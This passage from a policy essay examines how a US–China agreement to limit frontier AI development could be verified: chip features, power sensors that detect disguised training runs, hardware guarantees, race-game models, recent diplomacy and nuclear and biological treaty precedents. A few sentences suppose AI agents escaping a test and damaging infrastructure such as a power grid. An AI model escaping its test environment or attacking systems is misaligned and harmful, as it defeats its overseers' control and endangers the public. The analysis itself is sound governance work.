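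The scheme's main weakness is that the operator has the chips and may tamper with their firmware. The operator might also forge records of a run that never happened, so Baker and colleagues want further tests to detect this.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) admit that many of the ideal technical checks don't exist yet, but argue that physical access can often replace them. For example, an inspector standing next to a rack can confirm that it is off without any new technology. Baker and colleagues emphasize developing the technology more, partly because inspectors with more access can also learn more secrets.

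### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle answer all four of their questions, so if one failed, the others could still work.

| Layer | What it observes | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip used | Basic versions exist, with a poor security record | Models, code and data, if someone breaks the protection |
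| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Need development; the strongest need redesigned hardware | Parts of a model and its data |
| Analogue sensors | Power, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Early tests, with unsolved problems | Possibly a model's design |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees report | Could start quickly | Anything employees say beyond the agreed subject |
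| Interviews | Employees' answers and inconsistencies between them | Could start quickly | The same, especially if questions stray |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacked systems | In use now | Anything an agency manages to obtain |

Features built into chips would give the clearest view of compliance, but they are the hardest to trust. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such features from Intel and AMD in 2024 alone. Manufacturers often can't fix hardware flaws after production. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. At the same price per chip, replacing all 20.2 million frontier chips would cost about $600 billion.

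Taps and sensors avoid much of this expense because inspectors could attach them to existing chips. Precise results might require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a whole cluster connects to the outside world. This would take far fewer devices, but someone would still have to work out from the recordings what the cluster had been doing.

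The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, and frontier projects have involved a lot of people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could staff a secret project with a small, carefully vetted team, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

All six layers are meant to catch large violations, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, which is six times the MIRI ceiling. A government could therefore adopt everything Baker and colleagues recommend and still miss smaller runs that the MIRI draft would ban.

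### Inspection without theft

To be sure what a model is, an inspector would ideally examine its parameters, code and training data, but a developer won't show these to a rival.

Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" as a compromise. The inspectors supply and guard the computers, so they can trust the results. The developer controls the area around the computers and checks everything that leaves, including people and radio signals. The developer brings in its model and records, and the computers run tests that both sides agreed on. The inspectors take away only a "pass" or a "fail".

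Some chips can do something similar through a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets an approved program work on encrypted data without revealing it to anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version with Anthropic. Current chips are probably hackable, however.

A one-word answer protects secrets but is a poor basis for accusing a government. If a model fails, inspectors will want to know why, and each further answer reveals a little more. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might one day ask the follow-up questions and then have their memory wiped, though both sides would have to trust the auditor.

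Even a power sensor can leak secrets. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out that researchers have recovered the designs and parameters of models from the physical signals of chips. A slow meter for a whole building should reveal much less than a fast probe on one chip, but it also gives the inspector less information.

### Four power studies from 2026

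Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the signal for five seconds at a time. Their program distinguished training a model from running one, and from work unrelated to AI, with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training has a distinctive moment when the chip updates the model's parameters.

They then disguised training in four ways. The program caught at least 99% of the attempts with three of the disguises. It caught only 48% to 88% with the fourth, but an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer who escaped detection would still need more time or computing power.

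Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested Scher and Thiergart's idea of recording the permitted work and treating anything different as suspicious, so that an inspector doesn't need to predict how someone might cheat. In the main trial, on a single H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

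That is a very good result, but the model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson found a serious weakness. If an operator corrupts the original recording of permitted work, the monitor can miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors would have to witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with work that should trigger it.

A large training run uses thousands of chips, which alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that detects this rhythm, but did not test it in a real data centre. The simulated meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the meter still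 detected at least 87% of the runs disguised this way over a whole day. In small experiments, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to train a model equally well.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation took place, because the energy used per operation varies with the type of arithmetic and the numbers involved. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, power alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity for its declared type of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster type.

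With the strictest additional checks, including repeating the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. If that figure held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the operator could still hide the work of 5,900 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days. A meter may therefore work well for detecting model training but poorly for enforcing a precise cap.

### Hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious approach builds the rules into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip's use. The device could confirm roughly where the chip is and limit the total computation in a training run. It could also encrypt a model's parameters before they leave the enclosure, so that a thief without an approved chip couldn't use them. If governments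 wanted enforcement as well as information, the device could block forbidden work.

According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, an early report estimated that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work. Experts would then have to try hard to break the devices before factories produced them in large numbers. The effort so far has been small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in research grants for the idea in 2024, enough to buy about 140 H100 chips at $30,000 each.

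The United States and China would also have to trust the devices. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider adopting an existing design, developing a new one together, or using several designs side by side. A device that can block work could also be used to shut down a rival's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such block. That would help, but a government might reasonably fear that the other side had built in secret access.

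### When methods fail together

If no single check is good enough, inspectors can combine several. Suppose that sensors, interviews and spies each catch a violation 40% of the time, and that their successes are independent. Each misses 60%, so all three miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Together they catch 78%:

1 − 0.6³ = 0.784

But real verification methods aren't independent, because the same precautions can defeat several of them. A small, loyal team leaves fewer people to interview, recruit as informants or encourage to come forward. Work in a hidden building escapes every sensor installed in declared ones.

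Suppose that half of all cheats are careless and half are careful, and that each method catches 70% of the careless ones but only 10% of the careful ones. Each method still catches 40% of cheats on average. Together, the three methods catch 97% of the careless cheats and 27% of the careful ones, or about 62% overall. A government that breaks a treaty over superintelligence will presumably be careful, so the 27% rate is the relevant one.

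Repeated use of one method has the same problem. In the data-centre simulation, the best disguise left at least a 27% chance of detection in each five-minute period. A day has 288 such periods, so if they were independent, practically no run could last a day undetected, yet up to 13% did. Part of the gap arises because the daily test had a stricter standard for raising an alarm, but a disguise that works in one period will also probably work in the next.

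Verification methods are more useful in combination if evading one makes a cheat more likely to be caught by another. Tampering with thousands of sensors, for example, takes many people, which gives whistleblowers and spies more chances to expose it. Combining a sensor with a whistleblower programme may therefore be better than adding a second sensor that fails in the same way.

Detection also has to come in time. If inspectors visit every three months, the operator of 10,000 hidden chips can finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and copy the model elsewhere before the next visit. Finding the site later would prove the violation but wouldn't undo it. An alarm after three seconds is much more useful, provided that someone has the authority to act on it. Early detection would also make cheating less tempting.

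### The optimists' case and the sceptics' case

Optimists can point to the small number of chip suppliers and the burden of hiding a training run. Inspectors can also rely on the MIRI draft's rule that operators must switch off chips whose work nobody can identify. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore considers verification manageable at declared sites, even under a low limit, but it assesses only technical feasibility, not law, business or sovereignty.

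Sceptics' first objection is that most existing chips lack features for verification. External sensors help only at declared sites, so the gaps in the chip register matter a great deal.

Smaller and more scattered training is a bigger problem. If developers learn to train powerful models across many small sites, or on consumer computers, inspectors can no longer look for a large building or its obvious electricity use. Baker and colleagues think informants could still expose such a network because it would involve many people. That may be true of a network run by volunteers, but a government could build one with a few trusted staff.

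These measures do little about a model that someone has already published or stolen. Running one copy is too small a workload for this kind of monitoring to detect, and encrypting parameters could only prevent future thefts.

Sceptics also doubt that inspectors could recognise a violation. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* says that no physical trace distinguishes permitted computations from prohibited ones, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of the objective physical measurements that nuclear inspectors use. The 2026 power tests partly answer these doubts, because training does leave a trace. But a sensor can't tell a permitted medical model from a forbidden one, so inspectors would have to repeat parts of the declared training run and test the finished model.

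False alarms may be the most underrated difficulty. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day. The trial was too short to give a reliable rate, and inspectors could combine readings before reacting. The whole-building meter gives false alarms in only 0.1% of day-long observations, but across 1,000 data centres that is still about one a day. If one of the 1,000 was cheating, roughly half the alarms would be false.

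A false alarm about a rival's most important laboratory could start a diplomatic crisis. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, and later demand a temporary pause. This is sensible, but each step gives a real cheat more time.

The optimists seem right about very large training runs at known sites, where inspectors have many ways to notice something wrong, but the sceptics are probably right about small runs and finished models. Inspectors with good access could probably check a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP reasonably well, but nobody has shown how to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP against a determined government.

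### What inspectors could use now

Governments could start several checks immediately:

- a register of new chips, with visits to random samples
- inspections of declared data centres
- satellite searches for large sites
- whistleblower programmes and interviews
- ordinary intelligence work

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites Brundage and colleagues, who judge that the strictest kind of audit, with short-notice visits, hardware testing and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

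Power sensors need trials on large clusters, and network taps need engineering work and ways to interpret what they record. Confidential testing requires computers that both sides trust. Chips with hardware-enabled guarantees will take longer, since even the optimistic estimate of 18 months covers only prototypes.

A convincing demonstration would take place in a working data centre with several thousand chips. For a few months, the operator would run its normal business while a well-paid team tried to hide forbidden training, without telling the inspectors when or whether it was trying. The inspectors would have to catch nearly every attempt early enough to stop it, with few false alarms. A second team, working for the operator, would try to extract the operator's secrets from the inspectors' equipment.

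If the inspectors still passed after the hiding team had studied their methods, sceptics would have much less reason to call verification at known sites impossible. If the hiding team kept winning, governments would have to rely on more intrusive inspections or switch off more chips. Hidden sites need a separate trial, in which one government conceals a cluster of known size on its own territory and invites its allies' intelligence services to find it.

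## Would the United States and China agree, and keep to it?

Inspectors are useful only if both governments agree to a limit and then find it worth keeping. Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing towards superintelligence and holding back. The table gives made-up payoffs for one country, and the other country's are the same.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
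| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 2 |

Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 5 points instead of 4 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other not to race doesn't solve it, because each country would still gain by breaking its promise.

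### How detection and fear change the payoffs

Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability d. The honest country then resumes its own programme, and both end up with 2 points. Cheating on a rival that holds back is now worth, on average:

5 × (1 − d) + 2 × d = 5 − 3d

This falls below 4, the value of holding back, once d exceeds one third. In the earlier example of three overlapping checks, inspectors caught 27% of careful cheats, slightly less than the one third needed.

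Fear of losing control can have the same effect without any inspectors. If each government thinks that even a lone winner might lose control of its machine, racing alone may be worth only 3 points. A country then does best by copying its rival, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better only if p is above two thirds.

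Trust and detection can partly replace each other. If inspectors catch half of all cheats in time, the trust needed in this second case falls from 67% to 40%, because an honest country is less likely to end up with nothing. In the original dilemma, where racing alone is worth 5, a country needs 67% trust if inspectors catch half of all cheats and about 11% if they catch 90%.

Rivals also keep many agreements because they expect to deal with each other again, and cheating would lose them the benefits of future cooperation. This incentive works well for tariffs, but it may fail for superintelligence, because a country that believes superintelligence would permanently decide the rivalry would not expect to need the other side's cooperation afterward.

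### Which beliefs lead to a race

The order of the numbers matters more than their exact values, and *Against racing to AGI* gives the same warning about its own figures. The paper sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in order to dispute it. It argues that people overestimate the gains from winning, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race too.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tried to work out which beliefs produce which game. In their model, two states choose between a pause and a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They found four possible situations:

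| Situation | What the governments believe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Coming second is worse than the risk of catastrophe | Both race |
| Trust | A joint pause is best, but the rival may cheat | Both pause or both race |
| Subversion | The leader fears catastrophe, while the country behind fears it less and sees a chance to overtake | Only the country behind races |
| Safe Harmony | Catastrophe would be so costly that racing isn't worth it, whatever the rival does | Both pause |

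Preemption is most likely when the two countries are nearly tied, since cutting a few corners could then decide the winner. A pause becomes easier to sustain if winning brings a smaller advantage over the loser, or if neither side is sure it could build superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues concede that there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present, but argue there will be more as people become more worried. Their evidence for this is fairly weak. It includes open letters and opinion polls, and neither the signatories nor the people polled decide what the US and Chinese governments do. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

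*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that fear of coming second can keep rivals racing however large the shared catastrophe would be. Suppose every country would lose 1,000 points in a disaster, and the rival's race alone creates a 15% chance of one. If a country can join the race without adding to the danger, its expected loss from disaster is 150 points whether it joins or stays out, so the risk of disaster gives it no reason to stay out. The argument fails if a second racer would raise the risk by making both countries hurry, or if one country's restraint would persuade the other to stop.

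People seem to behave somewhat like these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players cut safety more when they fell behind, whether or not they generally liked taking risks. They became more careful when the risk to themselves was high. Governments may behave differently, but the result suggests that a country losing the race may be harder to restrain than the one leading.

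### "Racing to the Precipice" and the danger of knowing more

The usual starting point is still an early race model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

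If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 point if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The answer depends on what the teams know. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, then with n teams each chooses:

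safety = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If every team has full information, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, again up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it were any more cautious, the second-place team would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake it.

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

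| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does a higher µ, because cutting corners then matters less than skill. Surprisingly, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind. Sharing all the information is sometimes safer than each team knowing only its own capability, as in the third row.

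This result seems to count against inspections, which could show each country how close its rival is, but the teams in this model choose once and never see whether anyone else has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can watch each other, and suggests that its model may also apply to countries. If each company can immediately see the other stop, both will stop by a certain point, because each knows that the other will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster.

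In the model, each company may also doubt whether its rival is rational. With low trust, the companies always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or never stop, and high trust makes an endless race between rational companies very unlikely. Faster detection doesn't always help. At moderate trust, it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first, and only very fast detection removes that problem.

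In the next model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Companies always race if the danger is low enough and pace themselves if it is high enough. At levels in between, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies hide their newest AI models for longer, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone notices.

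The two results about information are compatible, because knowing whether the rival has stopped helps, but knowing how close the rival is can be dangerous. Inspectors should therefore confirm compliance while revealing as little as possible about how good a country's AI is, which is another argument for tests that give only a pass or a fail.

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable deal was very hard to get. Both men were describing a problem of trust, whereas the American government mostly talks as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by continuing whether or not the other stops.

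Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has led much of the AI diplomacy with China. In June 2026 he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). A government that believes this will put a very high value on racing while China holds back, and a very low one on holding back while China races. Officials may exaggerate in public, but their statements also affect how far China can trust them.

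### What the two governments have put in writing

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, before Trump returned to office. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written summaries of the meeting. This was a political understanding with no inspections, and it covered only one use of AI. It was probably easy to reach because neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine anyway.

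Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump.

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced two written lists of outcomes. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a communication channel for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. It also includes a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries are to conclude as soon as possible.

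The White House fact sheet lists the same dialogue and incident channel but calls the technology "super intelligence". It also says both sides agreed to use that name, which the Chinese list doesn't say. The difference is minor, but if the governments can't use the same name for the technology, agreeing on a definition of a forbidden machine will be much harder.

Neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Such alerts might cover a swarm of agents attacking a power grid, but perhaps not a swarm that escaped from a test and did little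 damage. An early warning about the escape could be just as useful.

On 10 November, Bessent told an American audience that he expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. His prepared remarks put an American expectation in writing but don't commit China to anything.

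### What officials said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, points out that no written statement released after the talks included the rule.

Bessent also described the rule inconsistently. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first version but probably not the second. The two sides would have had to choose between these versions if they had put the rule in writing.

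China's account was more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is compatible with Bessent's rule but doesn't confirm it. On 28 November, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had yet explained how the understanding would work.

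Trump went further than Bessent. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that he announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He didn't say what the guardrails were. He had told the same APEC summit that the United States would accept no globalist regulation. The statements are consistent if he means that two governments may agree on rules but the UN may not impose them.

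| Occasion | What the two governments wrote down | What officials added |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and an incident channel; a military crisis memorandum, on China's list | Trump was reluctant to add guardrails |
| 10 November 2026 | Nothing joint | Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing on military AI | Human involvement in military decisions; "joint guardrails" |

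None of this limits how capable an AI system may be. The incident channel could still help prevent a war if escaped American AI agents damaged something in China. The leaders' next chance to agree to more in writing was the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expected them to meet in mid-December.

### What China says it wants

China's foreign ministry said in May that the two leading AI powers should promote AI's development and improve its governance. At the White House in September, Xi said they should draw on each other's strengths "rather than guard against each other", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. He also wanted them to work together to prevent misuse of AI. Guarding against each other includes American chip controls, so China is asking for a concrete change as well as good relations.

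After the September summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that a fair relationship means rejecting a zero-sum game and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an article in a Chinese state-media supplement to the Los Angeles Times. He was talking about the whole relationship, but the principle conflicts directly with Bessent's view that America must stay ahead in AI. An agreement that froze each country's AI at its existing level would suit Bessent better than Wang.

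None of these statements includes an offer to slow AI development or a response to the American companies' calls for a slower pace. Xi's demand for human control could support a slowdown, but it could equally mean stricter supervision of systems that keep improving. China has also put its main diplomatic effort into the World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises members access to AI and doesn't limit the technology.

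Chinese state media and commentators would probably see a proposal to slow down as an attempt to protect the American lead, and Beijing might too. According to Asia Times (2026), they said before the September summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American controls and thought these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Amodei's plan gives them a reason to be suspicious of a slowdown, since it combines pacing with continued restrictions on chips for China.

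A plausible bargain would give China access to some American chips in exchange for some inspections. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China is building its own. If so, access to American chips is becoming less valuable to China, although access to Nvidia's newest chips would still be attractive.

### Military value and money

Both militaries want AI partly because it is fast. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military hopes to use AI to decide and act before its opponents can. In September, Pete Hegseth, who runs the American military, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Having a human check each decision slows the system down, and each side will worry that the other has dropped this check.

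Even a human who formally makes the decision may exercise little judgment. Liao warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the rules clearly specify which decisions people must make. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets has little time to assess it, and an inspector would find it hard to tell afterwards whether the officer had really considered it.

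Militaries would have to give up more under a limit on frontier models than under this rule. The same general model may write software, analyse satellite pictures and plan an attack, so a government can't easily give up the dangerous military uses while keeping the rest. A treaty that exempted military projects would be easier to sign but wouldn't cover the projects each side fears most.

Companies and their investors would also resist. Frudd reports that Trump said he could accept reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A cap would hurt identifiable shareholders as soon as a president announced it, while its benefit would be that a disaster didn't happen. Companies with computing contracts they can't cancel would have to keep paying for data centres they could no longer fully use.

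US state lawmakers, however, are introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace, according to the same ChinaTechNews report. They mostly object to electricity costs, water use and noise, so few are trying to stop superintelligence. Still, a president who wanted a limit might find voters readier to accept one than the industry expects.

### Ratification and the next president

If Trump and Xi agreed on a treaty, it would still need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Democratic control of Congress from January 2027 doesn't change this much, because no recent majority has come close to 67 seats. Supporters would need many Republican votes. China would then have to accept or reject any conditions the senators attached.

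An executive agreement doesn't need the Senate's two-thirds vote, but a later president can drop it easily. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice, and each time a new president withdrew from it. In practice, a president can also leave most ratified treaties without the Senate's consent, though doing so is usually more damaging politically.

The United States might not stay in a halt that lasted decades. If each presidential election had a one-in-four chance of bringing in someone who would withdraw, the chance that the country was still in the agreement after five elections would be 0.75⁵, or about 24%. Chinese negotiators can make the same calculation, so they would want to keep enough chips and trained researchers to restart quickly. American officials might take those preparations for a plan to cheat.

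Ratification is easier in China than in the United States. China's legislature rarely refuses what the leadership wants, and it approved the World AI Cooperation Organization's agreement less than four months after governments signed it. But the same lack of opposition makes a Chinese promise harder to trust. An American president who secretly broke an agreement with China would have to worry about Congress, the courts and the press, while Xi would have much less to fear from their Chinese counterparts.

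### Mistrust

Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese models were "dangerous" and that the best defence against them was to keep American laboratories at the frontier. The US government had tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met. This does not rule out an agreement, since rivals need agreements more than friends do. But it makes it hard to believe that either side has the two-thirds trust required in the earlier example.

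The choice of negotiators creates another risk. A centre at Fudan University noted before Trump's May visit that the first AI talks had run through diplomatic and scientific channels, but that trade teams now did most of the coordination. Trade negotiators have the advantage of meeting often, and they can offer chips or tariff cuts in return for restraint. However, a dispute over soybeans could interrupt talks about an escaped AI system. The two governments should keep the incident channel out of such bargaining, because each benefits from a warning even when relations are otherwise bad.

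The governments could build trust by starting with steps where they would lose little if the other side cheated. They could test the incident channel with an exercise, define three or four kinds of incident, and compare how they test models for hacking skills. Success would show that officials can work together and keep small commitments. It would be much weaker evidence that the governments would keep to a capability limit, because the gain from cheating is far larger.

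### Countries outside the pair

Trump suggested after Shenzhen that no other country was close to the United States and China in AI. If he is right, the two could begin an agreement without waiting for nearly 200 governments to join. But Scher and colleagues think the next developer might catch up in about two years if both stopped, and the spread of open-weight models could help it do so.

The race model shows why newcomers matter. With enmity at 1 and µ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Real countries are less equal and less hostile than these teams, so the figure is only illustrative. But a limit that two countries could keep might collapse once India, France or a Gulf state had a serious project of its own.

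The MIRI draft would keep advanced chips from countries outside the agreement. That would be awkward for China, which has spent 2026 promising countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America a larger share of AI. Many of those countries would see the agreement as two rich powers keeping the best machines for themselves, and China would have to explain why it had joined.

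## What earlier treaties on dangerous technologies show

Since 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has let a few powers keep nuclear weapons and asked everyone else to do without them. Governments have also banned biological and chemical weapons and phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but twelve years of UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced no treaty. American and Soviet leaders deeply distrusted each other when they signed the NPT, so mistrust alone can't explain which of these efforts succeeded.

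### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1958, Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which entered into force twelve years later. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* describes the treaty as a two-tier system. Five countries kept their weapons but promised to work towards disarmament and help the others with peaceful nuclear technology. The others promised never to seek the bomb, an arrangement Argentina called "the disarmament of the disarmed".

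In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

Some members cheated. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside the sites inspectors were visiting, and the inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined in 1985, made plutonium for weapons, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

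In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the arms-control specialist Robert Einhorn says the treaty's norm against proliferation helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, along with export controls, inspections and the threat of sanctions. Pessimists argue that the treaty mostly attracted countries that had little interest in the bomb anyway, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

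The membership figures could make the treaty look extremely effective even if it had stopped nobody. Suppose that 90 of 100 countries don't want the bomb, and all 90 join. The other ten want the bomb and build it, but five of them join too. Then 5 of the 95 members (about 5%) have the bomb, compared with all five non-members.

Statistical studies haven't settled whether the NPT limits nuclear proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* covers 13 quantitative studies, whose results vary. So few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons that reclassifying one or two can change a study's result.

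The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) surely made little difference to most of its members, which, like Iceland, were never going to build a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan are harder to judge. Both worked towards a bomb in the 1970s and stopped under American pressure, and the threat of losing American protection probably mattered more than the treaty. Both superpowers supported the NPT and gave up nothing to get it. The treaty also restricts materials that inspectors can weigh. They treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb.

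### The Biological Weapons Convention

Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, President Nixon ended the American offensive programme a year later, and the convention entered into force in 1975. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that used anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions, but learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik,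 defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. The long delay is a reason to worry about relying on whistleblowers to expose a secret AI project in a closed state.

Inspectors might not have found it either. A tank used to make vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory can replace a destroyed stock from a single vial. Governments tried to add inspections to the treaty in talks that began in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. AI companies have similar worries about inspectors.

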